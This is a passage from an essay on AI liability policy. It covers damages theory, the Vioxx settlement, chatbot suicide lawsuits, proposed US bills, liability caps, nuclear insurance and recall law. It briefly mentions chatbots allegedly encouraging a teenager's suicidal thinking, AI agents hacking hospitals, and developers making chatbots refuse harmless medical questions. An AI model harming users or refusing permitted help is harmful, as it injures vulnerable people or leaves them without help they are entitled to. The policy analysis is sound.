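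The chance of payment also depends on the size of the award. If one victim in ten sues and the law multiplies damages by ten, the larger awards may persuade all ten to sue, and the company will pay ten times the harm. In *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, Hylton and Miceli (2002) account for this effect and for the cost of litigation. Using older surveys of American lawsuits, they estimate that doubling damages would give roughly the right deterrence for injury cases overall. They call the figure preliminary, and it would be a poor guide to AI, where nobody knows how many injured users sue. They also found that society can be better off with fewer lawsuits when suing is expensive compared with the harm it prevents, so a multiplier that produces perfect deterrence may still waste money on legal fees.

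### How Vioxx became a $4.85 billion bill

The lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx show how American courts determine what a company pays for tens of thousands of injuries. About 20 million Americans took the drug between 1999 and September 2004, when its maker, Merck, withdrew it because a clinical trial had found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. Tens of thousands of people sued.

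Federal judges sent the federal cases to a single court in New Orleans, under a procedure called multidistrict litigation. Judge Eldon Fallon supervised the evidence and decided the legal questions the cases shared. Unlike in a class action, each claimant kept a separate lawsuit, because a 50-year-old runner and an 80-year-old smoker who both had heart attacks need different evidence and have different losses.

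The courts could not hold a trial for everyone, so Fallon and several state judges held a small number of test trials, known as bellwether trials. Their verdicts did not bind other claimants, but they showed both sides how juries reacted to the evidence. Of Fallon's six trials, Merck won four, a claimant won one and one ended without a verdict. In state court, a Texas jury awarded a widow $253 million in 2005, but an appeals court later overturned the award. After a little over two years of trials, Merck knew that it could win most of them but that a loss could be very large.

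In November 2007, Merck agreed to a global settlement of $4.85 billion without admitting fault. To qualify, claimants needed medical proof of a heart attack or a stroke caused by a blocked artery, and evidence that they had received at least 30 pills and taken the drug within 14 days of the injury. Administrators awarded points for factors such as age, severity and length of use, and deducted points for other risks such as smoking. Of the 49,893 people who enrolled, 32,886 received payments totaling about $4.35 billion, an average of about $132,000 each before lawyers' fees.

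The number of people who had taken Vioxx played no part in calculating Merck's settlement, though the total came to about $240 per user. A person who took the drug for years and stayed healthy received nothing.

Merck may not have paid for all the harm. David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration and several colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The 32,886 people who received payments equal 23 to 37 percent of that estimate. The true share was probably lower, because some of them had strokes and others would have had a heart attack without the drug. Dividing by p would have multiplied the payments by roughly three or four, without addressing whether $132,000 is enough for a fatal heart attack. Merck did face other costs, including lost sales, legal fees and $950 million that it later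 paid to settle government claims about its marketing.

### Proving the cause, and waiting for the money

The trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx shows how hard it is to prove what caused an injury. Patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at 1.92 times the rate of patients on a placebo. Of every 192 such events in people taking the drug, about 100 would have happened anyway and 92 were due to Vioxx. The chance that the drug caused any one of them was therefore 48 percent, slightly too low for a claimant who has to show that the drug more likely than not caused the injury. At 2.1 times the placebo rate, the chance would have been 52 percent.

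If courts applied the more-likely-than-not test mechanically, Merck would pay nobody in the first case, despite having caused 92 injuries, and everybody in the second, including many people whose injuries it had not caused. Courts don't rely on one statistic, and lawyers argued at length over each claimant's health and how long they had taken the drug. But the example shows why liability for actual harm can give poor incentives when the harm looks like an ordinary illness.

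The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (1984) that courts make a company pay in proportion to the probability that it had caused the disease, whether that was above or below 50 percent. In the earlier example, a chatbot flaw raises the number of users who have a serious depressive episode from 10 in every 1,000 to 12. If each episode costs $6,000, nobody can recover anything under the ordinary rule, but under Rosenberg's each person who has an episode would receive $1,000, because there is a one-in-six chance that the flaw caused it. Among 100 million users there would be 1.2 million episodes, and the developer would pay $1.2 billion, which equals the cost of the 200,000 extra episodes.

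A court could also make the developer pay before anyone falls ill. Each exposed user has an added risk of 2 in 1,000 of losing $6,000, which is an expected loss of $12. Across 100 million users, that comes to the same $1.2 billion. The total scales with the number of users, but the amount per user depends on the estimated added risk. It would be zero for a flaw that adds no risk and $120 for one ten times as dangerous. Of all the ways to charge per exposed user, this one has the strongest case for encouraging the right amount of care.

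A $12 payment to a healthy person does little for someone who later becomes ill, so it would make more sense to put the money into a fund for people who become ill. *TransUnion* would probably keep most claims by healthy users out of federal court anyway. The method also depends on a reliable estimate of the added risk. Unlike drug companies, chatbot developers generally don't run controlled trials before release. Usage data is hard to interpret because people who are already unhappy may use chatbots more, so it is unclear whether the unhappiness or the chatbot use came first. Randomized trials of new versions could help, since developers often release them to some users before others.

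Delay also weakens deterrence. Vioxx claimants began to receive settlement money in 2008, nine years after the drug went on sale, which was fast for a case of its size. A company that can earn 10 percent a year on its money only has to set aside $39 million today to pay $100 million in ten years. Interest on the award can offset some of this advantage, but by then the managers who skipped the test may have left, and the company may no longer have the money. An AI developer will probably also have replaced the faulty model many times before the first trial.

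### Lawsuits over chatbots and social media

The first AI lawsuits over actual harm have mostly concerned deaths. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Google, which had business ties to the company, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that the federal court allowed a product liability claim to proceed. The developer therefore could not end the case simply by arguing that a chatbot is a service. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the amounts, so other developers learned little about what they might have to pay for such a death.

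The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

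These families have one advantage over people who took Vioxx, because a chat log records what the product told the user and when. But it doesn't show what the user would have done without the chatbot. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in danger without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. The number of users in distress is therefore a poor measure of the harm the developer is liable for, and courts have to look closely at individual conversations.

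A Los Angeles jury faced a similar question about social media in March 2026. A 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube from age 6 and Instagram from age 9 said the platforms' addictive design had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70 percent and YouTube for the rest. It added $3 million in punitive damages, which brought Meta's share to $4.2 million and YouTube's to $1.8 million. Both companies said they would appeal.

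In the same week, the New Mexico jury's verdict in the child safety case came to $10,000 for each teenager it counted, while the Los Angeles jury valued one young woman's loss at 300 times that amount. A charge of $10,000 for every teenage user would match the harm if about one in 300 suffered as much as she did and the rest were unhurt. Neither trial established the actual proportion, so nobody can say which verdict came closer to making Meta pay for the harm it does.

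The Los Angeles case was a bellwether for well over a thousand others in California, and federal courts are handling a separate group. Multiplying $6 million by the number of claimants would give a poor estimate of the total, as the average Vioxx payment shows. The verdict still gives the companies a reason to negotiate, and later trials will show whether this jury was unusual.

### Proposals to extend liability for harm

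Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue existing liability law would work better than new rules. Eastland also reports few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes damage, or on how careful its developer must be. By contrast, law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) that the law needs to change before it can hold AI companies responsible.

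Several bills would make it easier to sue over harm from AI. U.S. Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, classes of people and state attorneys general sue developers in federal court. The bill covers financial and reputational losses and emotional distress as well as physical injury. Developers and the companies that deploy their systems could not use terms of service to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability.

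The bill would impose strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system, even if the developer had taken "all possible care". But in most design cases, the claimant would still have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. As in existing law on design defects, this requirement brings the test close to negligence. If no better design were available, the developer would not pay for the remaining harm, so the companionship feature in the earlier example could stay on the market. The bill would make defects easier to prove by letting a court infer one from the kind of accident, without evidence of exactly what went wrong inside the model.

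According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened before then. This would help existing victims but can't improve decisions developers have already made. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reports in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* that a broader Senate bill uses similar liability rules and adds a duty of care for chatbots.

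AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, can also injure people who have never used them. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Trahan's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service). It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have introduced a narrower bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, with both civil and criminal penalties (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The number of users is an especially poor measure of this kind of harm, because a single customer's agent could break into a hospital's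 computers and injure thousands of patients, none of whom would be counted among the developer's users.

The most ambitious proposal is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for state legislatures that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. It would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, on the ground that building such models is abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' labs, and that developers use contracts to pass liability on to smaller businesses that can't fix the model. The bill would void those contracts and exempt the smaller businesses from liability under the act.

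Harm counts as catastrophic in any of these cases:

- 100 or more people die.
- 500 or more people suffer substantial physical injury or illness.
- Property damage exceeds $1 billion within twelve months.
- Critical infrastructure suffers significant disruption.

The deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over any twelve months, and they can involve several models from the same developer. A widely used product can therefore reach the threshold even if its risk to each user is tiny. A chatbot that causes one death a year for every 10 million users will cause 10 with 100 million users and 100 with a billion. The risk to each user is the same, but only the developer with a billion users is strictly liable. A specialized model that kills one in 100,000 of its million users each year is a hundred times as dangerous per person, but it causes only 10 deaths, too few to reach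 the threshold.

The threshold also creates a sudden jump in liability. Suppose that each death causes a loss of $10 million and the developer has taken reasonable care. After 99 deaths, it may owe nothing, since claimants would have to rely on ordinary law. One more death makes it liable for all 100, a total of $1 billion. A developer that expects to finish the year near the threshold therefore has a very large incentive to prevent one death, while one that expects 20 deaths gets little extra incentive from the act. Each death after the 100th adds $10 million in liability, in line with the economic theory.

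Claimants might also struggle to prove that there had been 100 deaths. The dead are fairly simple to count after an explosion at a chemical plant. But if the deaths came from suicides or medical errors scattered over a year, a family would have to prove that the developer's models had caused 99 deaths besides the one they were suing over. Each could raise the same dispute about causation as the Raine case. The act removes the need to prove carelessness, but claimants would still have to prove what caused each death.

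The act would preserve all other claims. The institute also offers a companion bill that would cover smaller losses by classifying the most powerful models as products. Together, the two would come closer to making developers pay for all the harm they cause. A simpler way to remove the jump would be to apply strict liability from the first death, so that a developer's liability would rise steadily with the harm, regardless of how many users it had.

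## The case for capping liability

A developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes can't know in advance the most it could owe. Supporters of caps see this uncertainty as harmful because insurers struggle to price it and companies may withdraw useful products to avoid it. They would rather set a maximum beforehand, and some propose guaranteeing victims a source of payment in return.

### What a known maximum changes

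Suppose a developer faces two possible accidents each year. One has a 1 percent chance of happening and would cost $100 million. The other has a 1 in 100,000 chance and would cost $50 billion. The larger accident has an expected cost of only $500,000 a year, half that of the smaller one, but an insurer that promised to cover it would need access to $50 billion. Insurers usually cope with large losses by covering many customers whose accidents happen at different times. That works badly when thousands of customers depend on the same AI model. A $1 billion cap would limit the insurer's payout for one accident to an amount that private companies might be able to supply.

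The cap cuts the insurer's expected payment from $500,000 to $10,000 a year without reducing the cost of the accident, so victims or taxpayers bear the other $490,000. The developer's financial incentive to prevent the accident shrinks in the same proportion.

A high enough cap has no such effect on smaller accidents. A precaution that costs B and reduces the probability of an accident by p is worth taking if both the loss and the cap are at least B / p. In the faulty update example, any cap above $50 million still gives the developer a reason to run the $500,000 test.

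The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, argues in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* that a cap on damages would lower insurance costs, particularly for smaller developers. It also argues that heavy legal risk could create a "liability cartel" of large companies. The firm wants each defendant to pay only for its own share of the fault. Otherwise, a startup that was 10 percent responsible might have to pay the whole award if the other defendants are bankrupt.

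The cap may help startups less than the firm suggests. A company with $20 million can't pay more than that, however large its liability, so a $1 billion ceiling protects a large company far more than a startup. A cap also doesn't reduce the cost of defending a lawsuit. Startups would gain mainly if business customers required them to carry insurance and the cap made that insurance cheaper.

Andreessen Horowitz points to two American laws as models. Cessna stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986, citing the cost of lawsuits, and resumed in the 1990s after Congress barred most claims over small aircraft at least 18 years old. That law sets a time limit on lawsuits but doesn't cap damages. For childhood vaccines, Congress created a compensation program in 1986 as manufacturers were leaving the business. It pays injured people without proof of fault, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering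 and $250,000 for a death. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so revenue grows with the number of people vaccinated, while payments depend on who was hurt.

The policy writer Dean Ball also sees limited liability as part of the history of American innovation. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he lists COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and cell phone towers among the technologies that benefited from it. He suggests that AI developers could accept a regulator, or follow industry safety standards, in exchange for limits on liability. (OpenAI later hired Ball as head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*)

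Ball concedes that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. If he is right, capping liability for catastrophes would weaken deterrence only a little. But developers would then need some other reason to be careful, so his argument supports a cap only alongside effective regulation.

### Four kinds of ceiling

Laws limit liability in several ways, and some of the limits leave a large company owing much more than a small one.

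California's frontier AI law, SB 53, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish required safety documents, report a serious incident or follow its own safety framework. In 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which covers similar duties, with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law caps what an injured person can win in an ordinary lawsuit.

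A ceiling per violation limits the total only if something also limits the number of violations. A developer that fails to publish one safety document has probably committed one violation, whether it has a thousand users or a billion. New Mexico's consumer law has a ceiling of $5,000 per violation, but the jury in the Facebook privacy case found 43.9 million violations. American recall law deals with this by adding a maximum for a related series of violations.

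A ceiling per event limits the total for one accident, as in nuclear power.

The EU AI Act caps fines according to a company's turnover, or annual sales. For developers of general-purpose models, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For AI practices that the act bans, it is 7 percent or €35 million, whichever is higher, except that small and medium-sized companies face the lower figure. Turnover is a rough guide to the number of people exposed. Google's advertising revenue raises its maximum fine even for an AI product that few people use, and a company that gives away a popular model may have a low maximum.

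Finally, a law can grant immunity above a harm threshold, so a developer pays for ordinary accidents but owes nothing for the largest ones. Illinois considered this in SB 3444.

The table applies the four devices to companies with annual revenue of 1 billion and 100 billion, in dollars or euros.

| Device | Example | Revenue of 1 billion | Revenue of 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per violation | California's SB 53 | $1 million each | $1 million each |
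| Per event | Price-Anderson Act | $16.3 billion for the whole industry | $16.3 billion for the whole industry |
| Share of turnover | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €30 million | €3 billion |
| Immunity above a threshold | Illinois SB 3444, not enacted | nothing above the threshold | nothing above the threshold |

Only a cap set as a share of turnover rises automatically with a company's revenue. The nuclear cap does so indirectly, because each company contributes based on how many reactors it owns.

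### The nuclear bargain

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to persuade private companies to build nuclear power plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the limits on liability as crucial in establishing the industry. Money for the victims of an accident comes from three sources:

- The owner's private insurance pays the first $500 million. This is the most that insurers offer for one site.
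- If losses exceed that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total.
- A 5 percent surcharge can raise the payment to $165.9 million per reactor, which brings the overall limit to about $16.3 billion.

Above this limit, the industry owes nothing. Congress would decide whether to pay the remaining victims, and the act does not specify where the money would come from.

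In return for the cap, reactor owners accept all liability to the public for nuclear damage and give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. They must also buy insurance as a first layer of cover and help pay for one another's accidents. The known maximum has made this insurance affordable. The average site paid about $1.5 million for $500 million of cover in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

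The insurance system worked quickly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. By the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area, insurance was available to them. Adjusters advanced money for living expenses and asked families to return what they didn't use. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. In all, they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, though litigation continued until 2003.

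A much larger accident would take longer to pay for. Each reactor's owner pays at most $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full $165.9 million would take almost seven years. The money might also run out. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three reactors released radiation, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, a little over half of that. Critics call the difference between potential losses and the cap a subsidy for nuclear power.

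Sharing the cost also weakens the link between how careless an owner is and how much it pays. If one reactor causes $16.3 billion in damage, its owner pays $165.9 million beyond its insurance, which is about 1 percent of the total and the same amount as the owner of a blameless reactor pays. The careless owner would have other losses, including the reactor itself, and the other owners have a reason to monitor one another's safety. But much of the pressure to be careful comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects every plant, and no American agency licenses AI models in this way.

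Ball suggests a similar pool as a possible long-term answer to AI catastrophes, but it would have far fewer members. Five leading developers would each have to contribute $3 billion to raise the $15 billion that 95 reactors can provide, and the fund would fall short if an accident bankrupted one or two of them.

The nuclear rules also take exposure into account. For reactors below 100 megawatts, the insurance an owner must carry ranges from $4.5 million to $74 million, depending partly on local population density. An AI law could likewise require more insurance as a model gains users, without charging the developer a penalty for each user.

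### Europe drops its cap on identical defects

The European Union has moved away from caps on compensation. Its 1985 product liability directive made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but let each country cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The cap had to be at least 70 million ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro. The option was a concession to countries with a tradition of capping strict liability. Germany set its cap at €85 million, and Spain adopted one too.

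A cap of this kind would matter especially for AI, because everyone who uses a hosted model is using an identical item. Suppose Germany's rule applied to the faulty update, and fifty people each lost €2 million. Their losses would total €100 million, so each would receive 85 percent, or €1.7 million. If the update had ten times as many users and injured 500 people, each would receive only €170,000. The developer would owe the same €85 million either way, and each victim would get less simply because the product was more popular. (German victims could still sue for the rest under ordinary negligence law, which has no such cap.)

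The replacement directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, contains no option to cap total liability and bars member countries from adding rules that depart from its own. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI systems. Its main concession to small software makers, much narrower than a cap, lets a manufacturer that builds their software into its own product agree by contract not to recover from them what it pays to victims. The injured person still receives full compensation, and the manufacturer bears the cost.

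The EU now caps the fines that an AI developer pays to public authorities but not compensation for injured people. This seems sensible because a fine depends on how seriously regulators view the breach and so has no natural limit, whereas compensation is limited to the victims' losses.

### Illinois considers immunity for catastrophes

In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly. The bill would have gone further than any of these caps by freeing developers of the most expensive AI models from liability for "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person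 did it.

A developer would have lost this immunity if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it had merely been careless. It would also have had to write and publish its own safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its safety tests. A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to follow certain EU rules or by letting a federal agency test its models.

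The bill would have created a sudden drop in liability. If a careless developer's AI agent attacked a hospital system and killed 99 people, with losses of $10 million each, the families could sue for $990 million. If the agent killed one more person, the developer would owe the families nothing. At the same threshold, the ARCH Act would make the developer strictly liable.

OpenAI testified in favor of the bill. A spokesperson said the approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The company also hoped state laws would shape a national framework. These are good reasons to support common safety rules, but they don't justify letting a careless developer pay nothing after a catastrophe.

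Its rival Anthropic opposed the bill. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable regardless of their state of mind, and that proving intent would be very hard. Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that supported a competing bill, said its poll found that 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). As the group described it, the poll question did not mention the safety documents that companies would have to publish, so the result may overstate opposition to the actual bill.

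In May, OpenAI disavowed the immunity. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company had backed the bill to help align state and national safety standards and had said nothing about the liability provision. That explanation is hard to accept because the provision was central to the bill, and Camryn Cutinello of The Daily Line described the bill as an OpenAI initiative.

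SB 3444 never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's record of *SB3444* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers. SB 315's "safe harbor" differs from the one in SB 3444. It lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

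Federal protection from liability looks unlikely under the current administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15, 2026 that AI companies wanted a liability exemption and should not get one. "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable," he said (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). The request under discussion that week, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was for a waiver to let companies hold certain conversations about safety, not for immunity from liability for accidents.

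Bessent repeated his position on CNBC on September 21. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he objected to companies warning of a 10 percent chance of an extinction-level event while asking the government to take over their liability. His example shows a limit of his policy, since nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Even for smaller disasters, refusing a liability waiver doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay, since there are few precedents on who is liable when an AI agent causes damage.

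### Do caps make people less careful?

Medicine provides most of the evidence on this question. Many American states cap what a malpractice victim can win for pain and suffering, and several chose a limit of $250,000. Because states adopted their caps at different times, economists can compare changes in patient safety between states with a new cap and states without one.

*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compares five states that introduced caps on malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 with other states. Complications that good hospital care should usually prevent, such as surgical tools left inside patients and infections from catheters, gradually became more common in the five states after the caps, relative to the comparison states. The increase included complications that rarely lead to lawsuits, which might mean that hospitals became less careful in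 general, or that something else was changing in those five states.

Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, found a similar result in American birth records from 1989 to 2001: caps on pain and suffering damages led to more complications and more medical procedures. But complications fell when states stopped making one defendant pay for another's share of the fault, perhaps because what doctors owed then depended more on their own conduct. These findings support Andreessen Horowitz's proposal on shared fault better than its proposal for a cap.

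Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used national hospital records and found no decline in the quality of care after states adopted caps. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies of liability and care, including studies of caps. The table shows how the findings divided; some studies measured more than one outcome.

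| Outcome | Studies | No link with liability | Some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth outcomes | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, including safety indicators | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Most studies found no link, but counting them this way gives a weak study as much weight as a strong one. Deaths are also an imprecise measure of carelessness, because most hospital deaths have other causes.

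For many years, active-duty members of the American military could not sue over negligent treatment at military hospitals, although their families could. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared the two groups and also used the closure of some base hospitals, which sent service members to civilian doctors whom they could sue. Complete immunity from service members' lawsuits reduced spending on their hospital care by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of the care that doctors provide out of fear of lawsuits may have little value. The same fear could lead AI developers to waste money, for example by making a chatbot refuse harmless medical questions.

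Evidence from outside medicine also gives caps some support. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), Rubin and Shepherd linked limits on lawsuits in American states between 1981 and 2000 to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding road accidents. They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper. The estimate covers several kinds of reform, and states that limited lawsuits may have differed in other ways. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok found that small planes had fewer accidents after they reached 18 years old and their manufacturers no longer faced claims, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Chatbot users can also take care, for example by checking a drug dose, but they have much less control over a hidden defect than a pilot has over a flight.

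Findings on medical malpractice caps transfer poorly to AI developers. Insurers pay most malpractice awards and often charge careless doctors little more than careful ones, so a cap barely changes what a doctor stands to lose. A cap would matter more to a large AI company that pays much of an award itself. Most malpractice caps also leave medical costs and lost earnings fully recoverable, while a per-event cap would limit total compensation for all kinds of loss.

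Nuclear plant operators are a closer match for a company that could cause far more damage than it would have to pay for. But no American nuclear accident has exhausted even the first layer of insurance, and federal inspectors oversee every plant, so the industry's record provides little evidence of how the cap alone affects operators' caution.

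## How product recall law weighs reach and severity

Recall law deals with the period after a company first sees signs of a defect, when further injuries can still be prevented, whereas penalties, compensation and caps determine what a developer pays after a failure. In the United States, a company that learns it has sold a dangerous product must tell a regulator. It usually has to repair the product, replace it or refund the price, and it can owe a penalty if it delays. The number of people exposed affects how much harm each day of delay will do.

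Suppose the faulty chatbot update stays online for five days and causes its fifty injuries at a steady rate. It injures ten people a day, at a cost of $20 million. A developer that notices the problem after one day and withdraws the update immediately prevents forty injuries and $80 million in losses. At the same risk per user, a developer with 1 million users would prevent losses of $800,000 on average. If N people are using a faulty system, r is the chance that it injures any one of them on a given day, and ℓ is the average loss per injury, then each day of delay costs

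N × r × ℓ.

A penalty per exposed user can leave a developer with little reason to withdraw an update quickly. If all 100 million people use the update on the first day, the developer already owes $1 billion at $10 each, and leaving it online for four more days adds nothing. Harm-scaled liability adds $20 million a day if the injured people sue and win. Recall law creates a duty to act that doesn't depend on lawsuits and can begin before anyone gets hurt.

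### What makes a defect a substantial hazard

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the federal agency responsible for most household goods, from toys to treadmills. It can order a recall when a product presents a "substantial product hazard". Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a product can meet that test by breaking a safety rule in a way that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. A product that breaks no rule can also meet it, if a defect creates such a risk because of one of these factors or for some other reason:

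- the pattern of the defect, including whether it comes from the design, the construction or the instructions, and when it appears
- the number of defective products distributed
- the severity of the risk

Under Consumer Product Safety Commission regulations, one of these factors can be enough to make a defect a substantial hazard. Even a single defective item can qualify if the possible injury is serious or likely. But a few defective items ordinarily don't qualify if they could not seriously hurt anyone and are unlikely to cause even minor injuries.

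A modest risk can therefore become a substantial hazard when many products carry it, but a deadly defect can be one even when few products have it. Suppose a thousand anesthetists use an AI tool that occasionally misplaces the decimal point when it calculates a dose. The tool would qualify under this test despite having few users. A chatbot that is sometimes curt with 100 million people would not, because curtness is unlikely to injure anyone.

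The agency calls a risk severe if the possible injury is serious or if injury is likely, so a toy that often pinches fingers and a heater that very rarely explodes can both count as severe. It also considers who is exposed, such as children or elderly people, and how many of the products consumers still have. These factors are much the same as the probability and gravity in Learned Hand's formula, but the agency weighs them case by case instead of multiplying them.

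Not every dangerous product is defective. The regulations give the example of a knife, which must be sharp to be useful. But a kite made of material that conducts electricity is defective if it could reach a power line, even though the material also makes the kite more beautiful. This distinction would be hard to apply to chatbots, because any model that answers medical questions will sometimes be wrong. A regulator would have to decide how often a useful product can be wrong before it counts as defective.

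### The duty to report in doubt

Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must immediately report to the CPSC any information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. This information might be a customer complaint, a laboratory test, a lawsuit or a request to return goods.

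Companies should report a defect without waiting for a serious injury. When a defect first appears, usually nobody knows how many people it will reach or how likely it is to hurt them, and the regulations urge companies to report if in doubt. A 48 percent chance that a product is dangerous is a very good reason to report it. In a lawsuit, however, the same uncertainty helps the company, because a claimant who can show only a 48 percent chance that a drug caused a heart attack will normally lose.

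The duty also helps with a weakness of harm-scaled liability, which can discourage a company from investigating because good records make the company easier to sue. For recall purposes, the CPSC assumes that a company knows whatever it would have learned from a reasonably prompt investigation. Information counts as known once it reaches an employee who should recognize its significance, even if no senior manager hears about it. Under the same rule, an AI developer would gain nothing by leaving complaints about dangerous medical advice unread.

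Reporting a problem can still hurt a company, since injured people learn from a recall whom to sue and customers may be frightened away. The rules reduce this risk slightly by letting a company report a problem while denying that its product is defective. In its guidance on penalties, the Consumer Product Safety Commission also promises not to count the number of products against a company that recalls more than necessary out of caution. The promise doesn't cover a company that recalls too many because it is unsure which ones are faulty. That exception seems unwise, because such a company may be tempted to wait until it is sure.

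### Why the count stops at 143 products

A company that knowingly fails to report can owe a civil penalty, and "knowingly" includes what a reasonable person in its position would have known. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* provision for consumer products, each product involved is a separate offense, so the maximum penalty at first grows with reach. To decide how much to seek, the CPSC must consider:

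- the nature of the defect
- the severity of the risk
- whether anyone was injured
- the number of defective products distributed
- the size of the business, including how to avoid undue harm to small ones

The agency may also consider the quality of the company's safety program, any earlier violations and what the company gained by breaking the law.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) set the maximum penalties at $120,000 for each violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations, starting in January 2022. If each product counts as a separate violation, a company reaches the series maximum with its 143rd product, so the maximum penalty is the same for 200 products as for 5 million.

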